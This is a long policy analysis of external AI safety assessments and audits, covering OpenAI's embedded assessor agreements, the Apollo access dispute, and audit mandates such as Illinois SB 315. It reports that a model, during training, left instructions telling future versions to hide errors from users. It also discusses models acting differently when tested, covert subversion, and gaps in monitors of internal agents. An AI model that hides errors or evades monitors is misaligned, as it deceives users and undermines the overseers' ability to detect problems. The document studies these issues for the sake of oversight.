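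The announced arrangement with Apollo and Transluce starts from OpenAI's own account of its safety. OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases, the structured arguments that its systems are acceptably safe. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had defined third-party assessments as evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence" for claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. An assessor who starts from a developer's claims can find that one of them is false, but is less likely to find a danger the developer has made no claim about. A broad survey would look for such dangers.

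Goodfire's engagement looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training and fix undesired behaviour, and OpenAI's staff are the main readers of the results. This work may well make the models safer, but Goodfire probably shouldn't be counted as an independent assessor, which leaves three rather than four.

As thezvi notes, none of the four engagements checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Transluce's second assessment may come closer, because OpenAI intends to give Transluce information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. Transluce has said its current access is not comparable to an employee's, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

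Apollo's contact with OpenAI employees is tightly controlled. Boise State Public Radio reported that if someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't use this channel to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI says it has a process for providing statements about things that assessors learn informally.

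### Control over publication

Evaluators also had to negotiate over what they could tell the public. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff required the right to review and approve its post. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers still could not tell whether the approval requirement had changed what METR wrote.

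In a pilot that summer, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses, and OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, though they said they expected more transparency in future.

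METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their access changed while they worked. Reuters reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, which became six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps in the data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

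The evaluators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after feedback from OpenAI. They said that nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, apart from redactions of non-public information, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting. This suggests that a developer can influence a report even without a right to approve it, because the evaluator wants developers to keep inviting outsiders.

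Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies routinely use such clauses. In a safety assessment, the definition of "confidential" matters a great deal, because the details a company most wants to keep secret may be the ones that show how dangerous a model is.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It said only new firms needed its approval, while they got to know its models. This explanation doesn't quite fit SecureBio, which had already published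 a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and still needed permission a week later. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Apollo's contract with OpenAI lets OpenAI request the redaction of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. Requiring confirmation is reasonable because an employee may be mistaken, but the rule could keep a correct and damaging remark out of the report if Apollo cannot access the evidence that would confirm it.

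Even the best contract terms so far have left gaps in what the public can read. METR spent months investigating, with deep access, for its November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, says that METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the possible bottlenecks. METR stated that the public version omits some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk, so readers cannot check the most important point for themselves.

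### The Apollo dispute

In early December, less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, a dispute over one of the four agreements became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had reduced the entire assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said he was disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while discussions were continuing (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

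Chen said that Apollo's access covered OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, along with contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae reports that he confirmed he meant the reinforcement learning run on which OpenAI had used the most computing power to date. The access he described seems very similar to the scope OpenAI had announced for METR. Apollo's announced scope was wider, covering "selected public and unreleased models".

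The two statements may conflict less than they seem to. Apollo plans to assess its four claims in two stages and to publish two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on everything else. If the stages match the reports, a single training run could be a sensible place to begin, and Chen did speak of "initial" access. Meinke complained that OpenAI treated the single run as the full scope. It therefore matters whether Apollo has a right to further access or only permission to ask for it.

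Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement is inaccurate. The terms Apollo published do not resolve the matter. They limit access to agreed claims, specific models and evaluation periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and they allow OpenAI to withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or involves intellectual property. A company could probably provide very little and still comply with these terms.

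Nightingale, the safety group whose founder had criticised the programme in November, wrote in a memo that the access on offer fell short of OpenAI's announcement, which itself fell short of Altman's promise. It considered the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and thought Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Outside experts who spoke to TechCrunch also doubted that Apollo could credibly judge whether OpenAI's models were aligned. As of 5 December, the talks were continuing and Apollo's final report had no published date.

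### What Apollo's access could support

Apollo's first claim is that training did not incentivise subversion, meaning covert action against the developers' intentions. To test this, Apollo can look for cases where a model received a high reward after doing something underhand. UA.News reports that Apollo would get the results of reinforcement learning runs, along with the rewards and any available reasoning. Such records can reveal covert behaviour. OpenAI itself had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions to hide errors from users.

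If Apollo found such a reward in one large run, that would disprove the claim, but finding none would not confirm it for OpenAI's models in general, or even for all of the one model's training. Developers train a model in several stages, and an earlier stage could have taught it something that does not appear in the records of this run.

The second claim is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion. Apollo is well placed to test this because it can query the models itself and choose its own methods. The checkpoints from one run would be enough for it to reach a useful conclusion about one model. Apollo and OpenAI showed in earlier research that models may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and access can't fully remove this weakness in the evidence.

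Records of a training run can't support the third claim, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, because internal use is separate from training. Apollo would need records of what OpenAI's employees asked the models to do and what the models did. The access announced in November includes monitoring systems and flagged behaviours, which would help, but the flagged behaviours are only those that OpenAI's monitors caught. The summer pilot had revealed weaknesses in the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood have not verified this.

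Apollo would therefore have to read a random sample of the unflagged records too. Suppose that employees used the models in a million sessions, and that Apollo read 3,000 and found nothing. By the formula for clean samples, the upper limit on the rate of subversion at 95% confidence would be 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 0.1%, which is about 1,000 sessions. The calculation also assumes that Apollo would recognise an attempt, although subversion is by definition covert. With good access, Apollo might be able to say that it found no attempts, but the claim that there were none is much harder to support.

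The fourth claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Apollo could instruct a model to pursue a hidden aim and see whether OpenAI's monitors detect it in the model's written reasoning. One run, with its transcripts and monitors, would allow a fair test for one model. But a model that hides an aim because a tester told it to may reason more openly than one that acquired the aim in training. As in METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report, the written reasoning would be poor evidence if training had put pressure on it, so Apollo would also need the records of OpenAI's interventions in training.

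If Meinke's description is right, Apollo could say something useful about part of the first claim and, for one model, about the second and fourth, but almost nothing about the third. With the access announced in November, it could say considerably more, provided that the "selected" models and "relevant" data included the worrying ones.

### Why developers limit access

Developers give security as one reason. Some information about a model's weaknesses would help criminals, and each outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* page, for example, reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

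Evaluators who work for several developers could also carry trade secrets, such as details of training methods or computing power, from one to another. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded in one company from working at another at the same time. METR has instead separated its team at Anthropic from the rest of the organisation, so that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

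These reasons justify some limits better than others. Company laptops that never leave the building protect secrets without narrowing what an evaluator can examine, and redactions keep secrets from the public while still letting the evaluator see the evidence. Security and trade secrecy don't obviously justify letting an evaluator study a company's largest training run but not a smaller one. An observer in the room would also protect secrets, but could discourage employees from speaking frankly. A ban on working for two developers could prevent comparisons such as METR's review of four companies in the spring if it covered whole organisations.

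OpenAI also argues that embedded assessments have no settled standards yet and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Starting small is sensible when something is new, and Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, but the argument would be more persuasive if Altman had promised a small start. Boise State Public Radio quotes Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed researchers, who called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Anthropic's agreement with METR is some evidence that a developer can offer more even without settled standards, though the agreement covers only one trusted evaluator.

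### How these engagements compare with the accounting forms

The embedded assessments are hard to classify in accounting terms because they resemble both agreed-upon procedures engagements and audits. As in an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the developer and the evaluators must agree in advance on what the work will cover. But like auditors, the evaluators choose many of their own tests and draw conclusions, which a practitioner in an agreed-upon procedures engagement may not do.

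Evaluators lack much of what supports an auditor's conclusion. No fixed standard defines "subversion" or determines how much evidence is enough to say that training did not encourage it. An auditor who expects a restriction to prevent any conclusion must normally decline the work, whereas an evaluator may reasonably accept it, because even partial access may reveal something useful. Apollo's commitment to list the questions it could not assess partly serves the purpose of an accountant's scope limitation, but Apollo will have to describe how serious each gap is without the standard forms auditors use.

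Employees' statements also have different roles. Management's written confirmations carry little weight in an audit, but under Apollo's terms a formal statement from OpenAI can determine whether some information becomes public.

Nobody represented the public in any of these negotiations, whereas the older American rule for agreed-upon procedures gave every user of a report a say in the tests. The intended readers of Apollo's reports include people who have never heard of Apollo and could not have asked for a second training run. A bank that received an inconclusive report on a borrower could refuse the loan, but most readers of an inconclusive Apollo report have no similar transaction to refuse.

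## Scope set by law and by voluntary accord

Legislators can represent the readers who had no part in those negotiations by requiring an audit and specifying what it must cover. So far only Illinois has done this for frontier AI developers. California has regulated AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire one, the European Union has a voluntary code that includes outside tests of models, and six companies have signed an accord at the White House. Two older laws, one on large online platforms in the EU and one on hiring software in New York City, have already produced audits, which provide some evidence of how legally required audits work in practice.

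| | What the outsider checks | Criteria | Level of assurance | Who does the work | Who reads the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Compliance with the duties on safety frameworks, and internal controls | The statute and the developer's own framework | Not specified | A third party hired by the developer | State officials and the public, with redactions |
| **EU Code of Practice** | What a model can do or tends to do | State-of-the-art testing methods; the developer's own risk thresholds | None | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | The EU's AI Office |
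| **White House Accord** | Controls, monitoring and detection | Whether they operate "as intended" | Not specified | An "auditor or evaluator" | A committee of the company's board |
| **EU Digital Services Act** | Compliance with listed obligations | The law, as the auditor interprets it | Reasonable | An audit organisation hired by the platform | Regulators in full; the public with redactions |
| **New York City Local Law 144** | Selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity | A formula in the city's rules | None | An independent auditor | The public, in summary |

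### What an Illinois audit covers

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. A developer falls into this group if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and according to the law firm Hunton, no other state had required such audits before.

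Section 10 of the act defines most of the audit's subject matter. It requires a developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from models that employees use internally. The developer must publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Because the framework has to cover internal use, the auditor can't ignore a model just because the company never released it. This coverage improves on most of the outside checks developers had commissioned by the end of 2025.

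The Illinois statute limits the audit to "the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in Section 15, and the protections for whistleblowers are in Section 20. An auditor would therefore check whether the company followed its own plan for responding to incidents, but would not necessarily check whether it reported them on time. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act's obligations, and Latham & Watkins, another law firm, describes it similarly.

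Illinois requires more from a federal substitute than from SB 315 itself. A developer may follow an equivalent federal law instead of SB 315's rules, but the state can accept that law only if it requires independent audits of both catastrophic risk assessments and incident reporting.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the audit further. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, and only if the model contributes in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the attack would seem to fall outside this definition, however much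 damage it did.

### Whether the developer sets its own test

An Illinois audit will largely measure compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" each of the ten topics, but the act sets no minimum for most of them. A developer that commits to four weeks of outside testing before every release and one that commits to outside testing "where appropriate" would both have addressed the topic.

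The penalties may encourage vague promises. A developer that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation, for which the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million each later time. A vague promise protects the developer because it leaves the auditor little to check and the attorney general little to penalise. A developer that materially weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but a framework that was vague from the start requires no such notice.

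The ban on false statements is the main exception. A developer would probably breach Section 10 if it announced that its new model gave novices no significant help with biological weapons while its unpublished tests showed the opposite, even if it had followed its framework perfectly. To check compliance with this ban, an auditor has to compare the company's public claims with its private evidence. The assessors of Facebook and Google apparently did not do this with executives' promises about privacy. However, the ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith, so an optimistic reading of ambiguous test results would probably be lawful.

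### How much assurance it provides

SB 315 does not specify a level of assurance. It requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements. They contain nothing about AI models, and no comparable body of best practice exists yet for auditing frontier developers.

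The auditor's report must describe whether the developer "has substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. An agreed-upon procedures report would not be enough, because it has no conclusion. An accountant who followed the AICPA's attestation standards would also have to give reasonable assurance, because those standards don't permit a limited assurance review of compliance with a law. But SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to be an accountant or to use those standards. An AI research group could interview some managers, read the framework and certify substantial compliance, and it would be hard to show that the group had used the wrong standard.

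"Substantially" is also undefined. If a company's framework required a signed risk review before each of 400 releases and 12 reviews were missing, the company would have complied in 97% of cases. That seems like substantial compliance, unless one of the missing reviews was for the company's most dangerous model.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026), a column for accountants, describes this as a profession that does not exist. That is roughly right today, since the people who know how to audit and the people who know how models misbehave mostly work in different organisations. But under this wording, an accounting firm could qualify by hiring specialists, much as Brundage and colleagues proposed.

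The act's independence rules prohibit either party from having a financial interest in the other and prohibit the developer from making payment depend on the results. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace it the following year. The act doesn't expressly bar a firm that helped write the framework from auditing compliance with it, though the firm must disclose any conflicts of interest in its report. Accountants' ethical rules would treat such an audit as a serious threat to independence, but those rules may not bind other auditors.

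SB 315 gives auditors stronger access than most of the private contracts do. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. Strict limits on notes could conflict with the auditor's duty to follow auditing standards, which normally require records detailed enough for another experienced auditor to understand the work. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or the right to run a model. An auditor could argue that both are reasonably necessary, but the developer could reply that the act only requires it to provide materials.

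Anthropic, which will be subject to these audits, helped shape some of their terms. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that amendments to the bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and a group called Secure AI. The amendments clarified who could serve as auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. Legislators also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028. Anyone could read the resulting terms, unlike those of a private negotiation.

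### Who reads an Illinois audit

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow. Unlike METR under its agreement with Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to dispute a redaction.

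The act gives state officials only a redacted version of the reports, even if they ask for access, although the National Law Review told businesses that the state would get the full reports. A separate clause exempts any unredacted report in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. A regulator who wanted to check a suspicious redaction might have to use other legal powers.

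A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit, at their second assurance level, would cost at least that much. Developers will probably care less about the fine than about the embarrassment of being the only large developer without an audit.

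### California and New York

California passed its main frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to disclose their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. A large developer must describe how it uses outside assessors and report how far those assessors were involved with a new model, but it doesn't have to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while empowering public bodies to verify their claims. It also concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that could carry out evaluations.

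Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2024. That bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits of developers from 2026.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but legislators removed the clause before the governor signed the act in December 2025. The state amended the act in March 2026 without restoring the requirement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reported in July that neither California nor New York required independent audits.

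On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate the auditors themselves. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, only auditors on a state register may carry out these audits.

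Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that a company might still choose one because it can help reduce liability for harm. SB 813 also creates a voluntary tier of state-designated "independent verification organizations". Its sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, intends them to assess the safety risks of AI systems, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

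AB 1405 has much more detailed independence rules than Illinois's act. An auditor may not evaluate its own earlier work, or take an engagement if a financial, business or employment interest could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone to the audit who was materially responsible for the subject matter at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The report must state the audit's scope and objectives, which should make an unusually narrow audit easier to spot, but the auditor and client still decide the scope.

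Illinois will require audits but specify little about who is qualified to perform them, while California will register auditors but not require developers to hire them. California's definition of a covered audit appears to concern California law, so registration might not apply to an Illinois audit, even one carried out at a developer's San Francisco headquarters. But an evaluator that checked whether a developer was following its SB 53 framework might have to register, even if it considered itself a research laboratory.

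The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because national and international AI standards were still developing and a separate Californian regime could further fragment regulation. OpenAI supported both bills. On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that, as Mondaq reports, brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

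Congress might replace these state rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits under a uniform national standard.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

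Under the code, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests, before putting the model on the European market. The developer can skip the outside tests if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for suitable evaluators early enough and couldn't find any. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that skips the tests because it found no evaluators must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

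These are evaluations rather than audits in the sense used here. The outside evaluator measures what a model can do, and the developer compares the result with thresholds in its own framework. Nobody has to give an assurance conclusion on whether the developer followed that framework. The developer sends its account of the model's risks and any available reports from outside evaluators to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The public gets summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

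A company that operates in both places could therefore have outsiders test its models for Europe and audit its compliance for Illinois, and none of them would have to decide whether the company's framework permits too much risk.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called it "morally binding", but the National Law Review notes that it creates no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

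Each company agrees to four layers of controls and audits. Technical staff monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside party independently checks the same thing, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the third layer, under which each company will "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.

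The word "or" matters because an auditor, unlike an evaluator, has to reach a conclusion under fixed standards. The criterion is also weak because the company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a developer designed a monitoring system to read one in every hundred sessions in which its agents work on internal code, an evaluator could truthfully report that the system operates as intended, but the report wouldn't cover what the agents did in the other 99.

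The Accord doesn't specify who qualifies as independent, how the outsider should test the controls or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It mentions the confidence of customers and the public, but requires a report only to the board committee. According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may write the rules for their own examination. OpenAI has already presented its four November agreements as part of meeting its commitments, although the agreements differ greatly in scope.

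Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and that customers and regulators wouldn't know how much to trust either. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest, transparent methods and independent reviews of the assessors' work. Her firm sells such assessments and would probably benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and the National Law Review lists nearly the same omissions.

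An optimist about the Accord would say that vague promises often come before precise laws. Its signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations over time.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act sets a more precise mandate. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The list of audited obligations is almost the same for every platform and includes handling complaints, keeping a public archive of advertisements, and assessing and reducing systemic risks to elections, children and public health.

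A delegated regulation that the Commission adopted in 2023 requires auditors to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance. It divides audit risk into inherent, control and detection risk, as accountants do. Auditors must rate compliance with each obligation as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". They may not have sold the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Regulators get the full report, and the platform publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information.

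Platforms published the first reports in late 2024. EY had audited Meta's and Google's services, and KPMG had audited TikTok. Across the reports, the auditors reached positive conclusions on most obligations and negative ones on some. They declined to give a conclusion on others, in several cases because the Commission was already investigating the platform's compliance with them.

An auditor's reluctance to prejudge a regulator's decision is understandable, but these were often the obligations that readers had most reason to worry about. The reports therefore gave the least assurance where it was most useful. An Illinois auditor could face the same difficulty if the attorney general were already investigating a developer, and SB 315 has no rule for disclaiming a conclusion.

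The obligations also differ in how easily an auditor can test them. Two auditors should agree on whether an advertising archive contains a sample of the advertisements that actually ran. It is much harder to judge whether a platform's measures against election manipulation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as Article 35 requires. The platform has to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor doesn't have to accept them, but doing so is tempting when there are no agreed alternatives. Requiring reasonable assurance does not remove this problem, because an auditor needs suitable criteria to reach a high level of confidence.

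### New York City's bias audits

New York City tried to leave almost no room for judgement in the audits it requires. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year, and it must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules specify the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of men and 24% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

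The result resembles an agreed-upon procedures engagement in which the city chose the procedure. Two competent auditors with the same data should get the same number, and a job applicant can compare the numbers for different tools. There is no pass mark, but American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The impact ratio calculation doesn't cover age or disability, so a tool that rejected everyone over 50 could have perfect ratios. A tool that chose people at random would also do very well, even though it would be useless. In some circumstances, an employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' records, which can conceal bias. For example, two employers might each receive applications from 100 men and 100 women. If one selects 40 men and 20 women, and the other selects 20 men and 40 women, each has an impact ratio of 0.5. Their combined ratio is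 1, because together they selected 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women.

The law's main weakness has been its scope. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers are the first to judge whether their tools are covered, and those that decide they aren't don't have to tell anyone.

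In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer without a report might have had no covered tool. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that balanced, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them or stopped using the tool.

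A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring tools, and the city's helpline operators failed to direct 75% of the auditors' test calls correctly. This evidence concerns enforcement more than the formula, but a complaint-based system was unlikely to work well when applicants seldom know that software rejected them.

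### Comparable reports and missed dangers

New York City made audit results comparable by choosing a test so narrow that it misses many ways a hiring tool can be unfair. Illinois, by contrast, will let auditors examine any part of a developer's company that its framework covers, but the results may be very hard to compare.

For example, suppose one developer promises outside testing of every new model but releases one model out of ten without it. Another promises only to "consider" outside testing, and it does so ten times but never has any done. The auditor's report would describe a material deviation for the first developer and none for the second, so a customer who compared only the conclusions would choose the developer that did no outside testing.

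Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring every audit report to state a few facts in a standard format, such as how many models outsiders tested, for how long, and how many the company used internally before anyone tested them. These figures would be as easy to compare as impact ratios. But a company that knew the list in advance could improve its numbers without becoming much safer, for instance by giving outsiders plenty of time with its least capable models.

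A fixed test of the models themselves would go out of date even faster. If a law required every developer to report its model's score on one set of hacking tasks, companies would soon know what those tasks measured, and the models might be able to recognise them. Readers could still compare the scores, but they could infer less and less from them about what the models could do outside the test.

The Digital Services Act sets a common list of obligations and a common level of assurance, but gives auditors some freedom to choose their tests. This seems a better compromise than either American law, at least for obligations as concrete as keeping an advertising archive. Its audit reports are harder to compare on systemic risk, because two auditors can both claim reasonable assurance after measuring different things, and most of what people want to know about a frontier developer concerns risks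 of that kind.

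## Who should determine the scope

Even when a law requires audits, someone still has to decide most of what they cover. The candidates are the developer, the evaluator, the people who rely on the report, a body that sets standards for auditors, and the government. For example, if a developer's researchers use an unreleased model to edit the company's training code, an outside audit could ignore the model, test it for a week, or examine every change it has made. Each candidate has its own reasons for preferring one of these options, and some of those reasons have little to do with safety.

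### The developer

The developer knows its systems best. Its engineers know which version of the internal model has the weakest safeguards and which of last month's logs are incomplete. An outsider on a short visit could easily examine the wrong model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its members, the frontier developers, use this knowledge to bring in assessors when, and in as much depth as, they think most likely to produce useful results. The Forum says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it.

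A leak by an outsider also harms the developer, so the Forum wants assessors to receive only the information they need and to show beforehand that they can protect it. This concern is serious because nobody can take back model weights once they are stolen.

But the developer also has the most to lose from a bad report. When critics complained about OpenAI's November agreements, Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on frontier assurance, replied that assessors would get deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims", Boise State Public Radio reported. She may be right about which claims matter, but OpenAI was making that judgement about itself. Even an honest company will tend to direct outsiders to the risks it already worries about, because it can't show them problems it hasn't noticed. Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI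 could dictate different terms to each assessor, including very different amounts of time and access. This makes it hard to compare even two assessments of the same company.

Developers can reply that a fixed scope would be premature. The Frontier Model Forum points out that evaluations of dangerous capabilities have no technical standards yet, and that few organisations can do them rigorously and securely. A rule that made the few qualified experts examine models far from any danger threshold would waste their time. This is a good reason to ask developers where to look, but a much weaker reason to let them rule anything out, because an auditor can consider their advice and still look elsewhere.

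### The evaluator

An evaluator needs some control over scope because it can't know in advance where the evidence will lead. If the internal model is found to have switched off a log, the evaluator will want to know who noticed, whether other models do the same, and what in the training data might have taught them to. Under a contract that covers one model, it would need the developer's permission to pursue most of these questions. Apollo Research (2026) argues that AI agents choose their own strategies for reaching a goal, which makes their behaviour fundamentally harder to predict or verify. A list of tests written before the audit begins will probably miss some of those strategies.

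METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI for each company as a whole, rather than for a single model, and to combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to follow a standard process but adjust the scope as issues emerge, and to define their own metrics and criteria.

But evaluators also have interests and blind spots. METR's plan concerned loss of control, so an assessment that METR designed alone might spend little time on whether a chatbot encourages self-harm. A laboratory that has built an expensive set of tests for deception will be inclined to think deception matters most. Both could do honest work and still leave out most of what a hospital or a parent wants to know. An evaluator free to choose any scope could also run up a company's costs without limit.

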